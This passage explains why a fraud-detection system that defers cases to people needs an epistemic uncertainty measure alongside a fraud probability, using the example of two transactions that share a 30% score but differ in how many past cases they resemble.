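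Two transactions could each have a 30% chance of fraud, for example, but one might resemble thousands of past cases and the other none. A system that receives only "30%" can't distinguish them, even though its usual rule for deferring is reliable for the first and doubtful for the second. It could treat them differently if it also received a measure of epistemic uncertainty.
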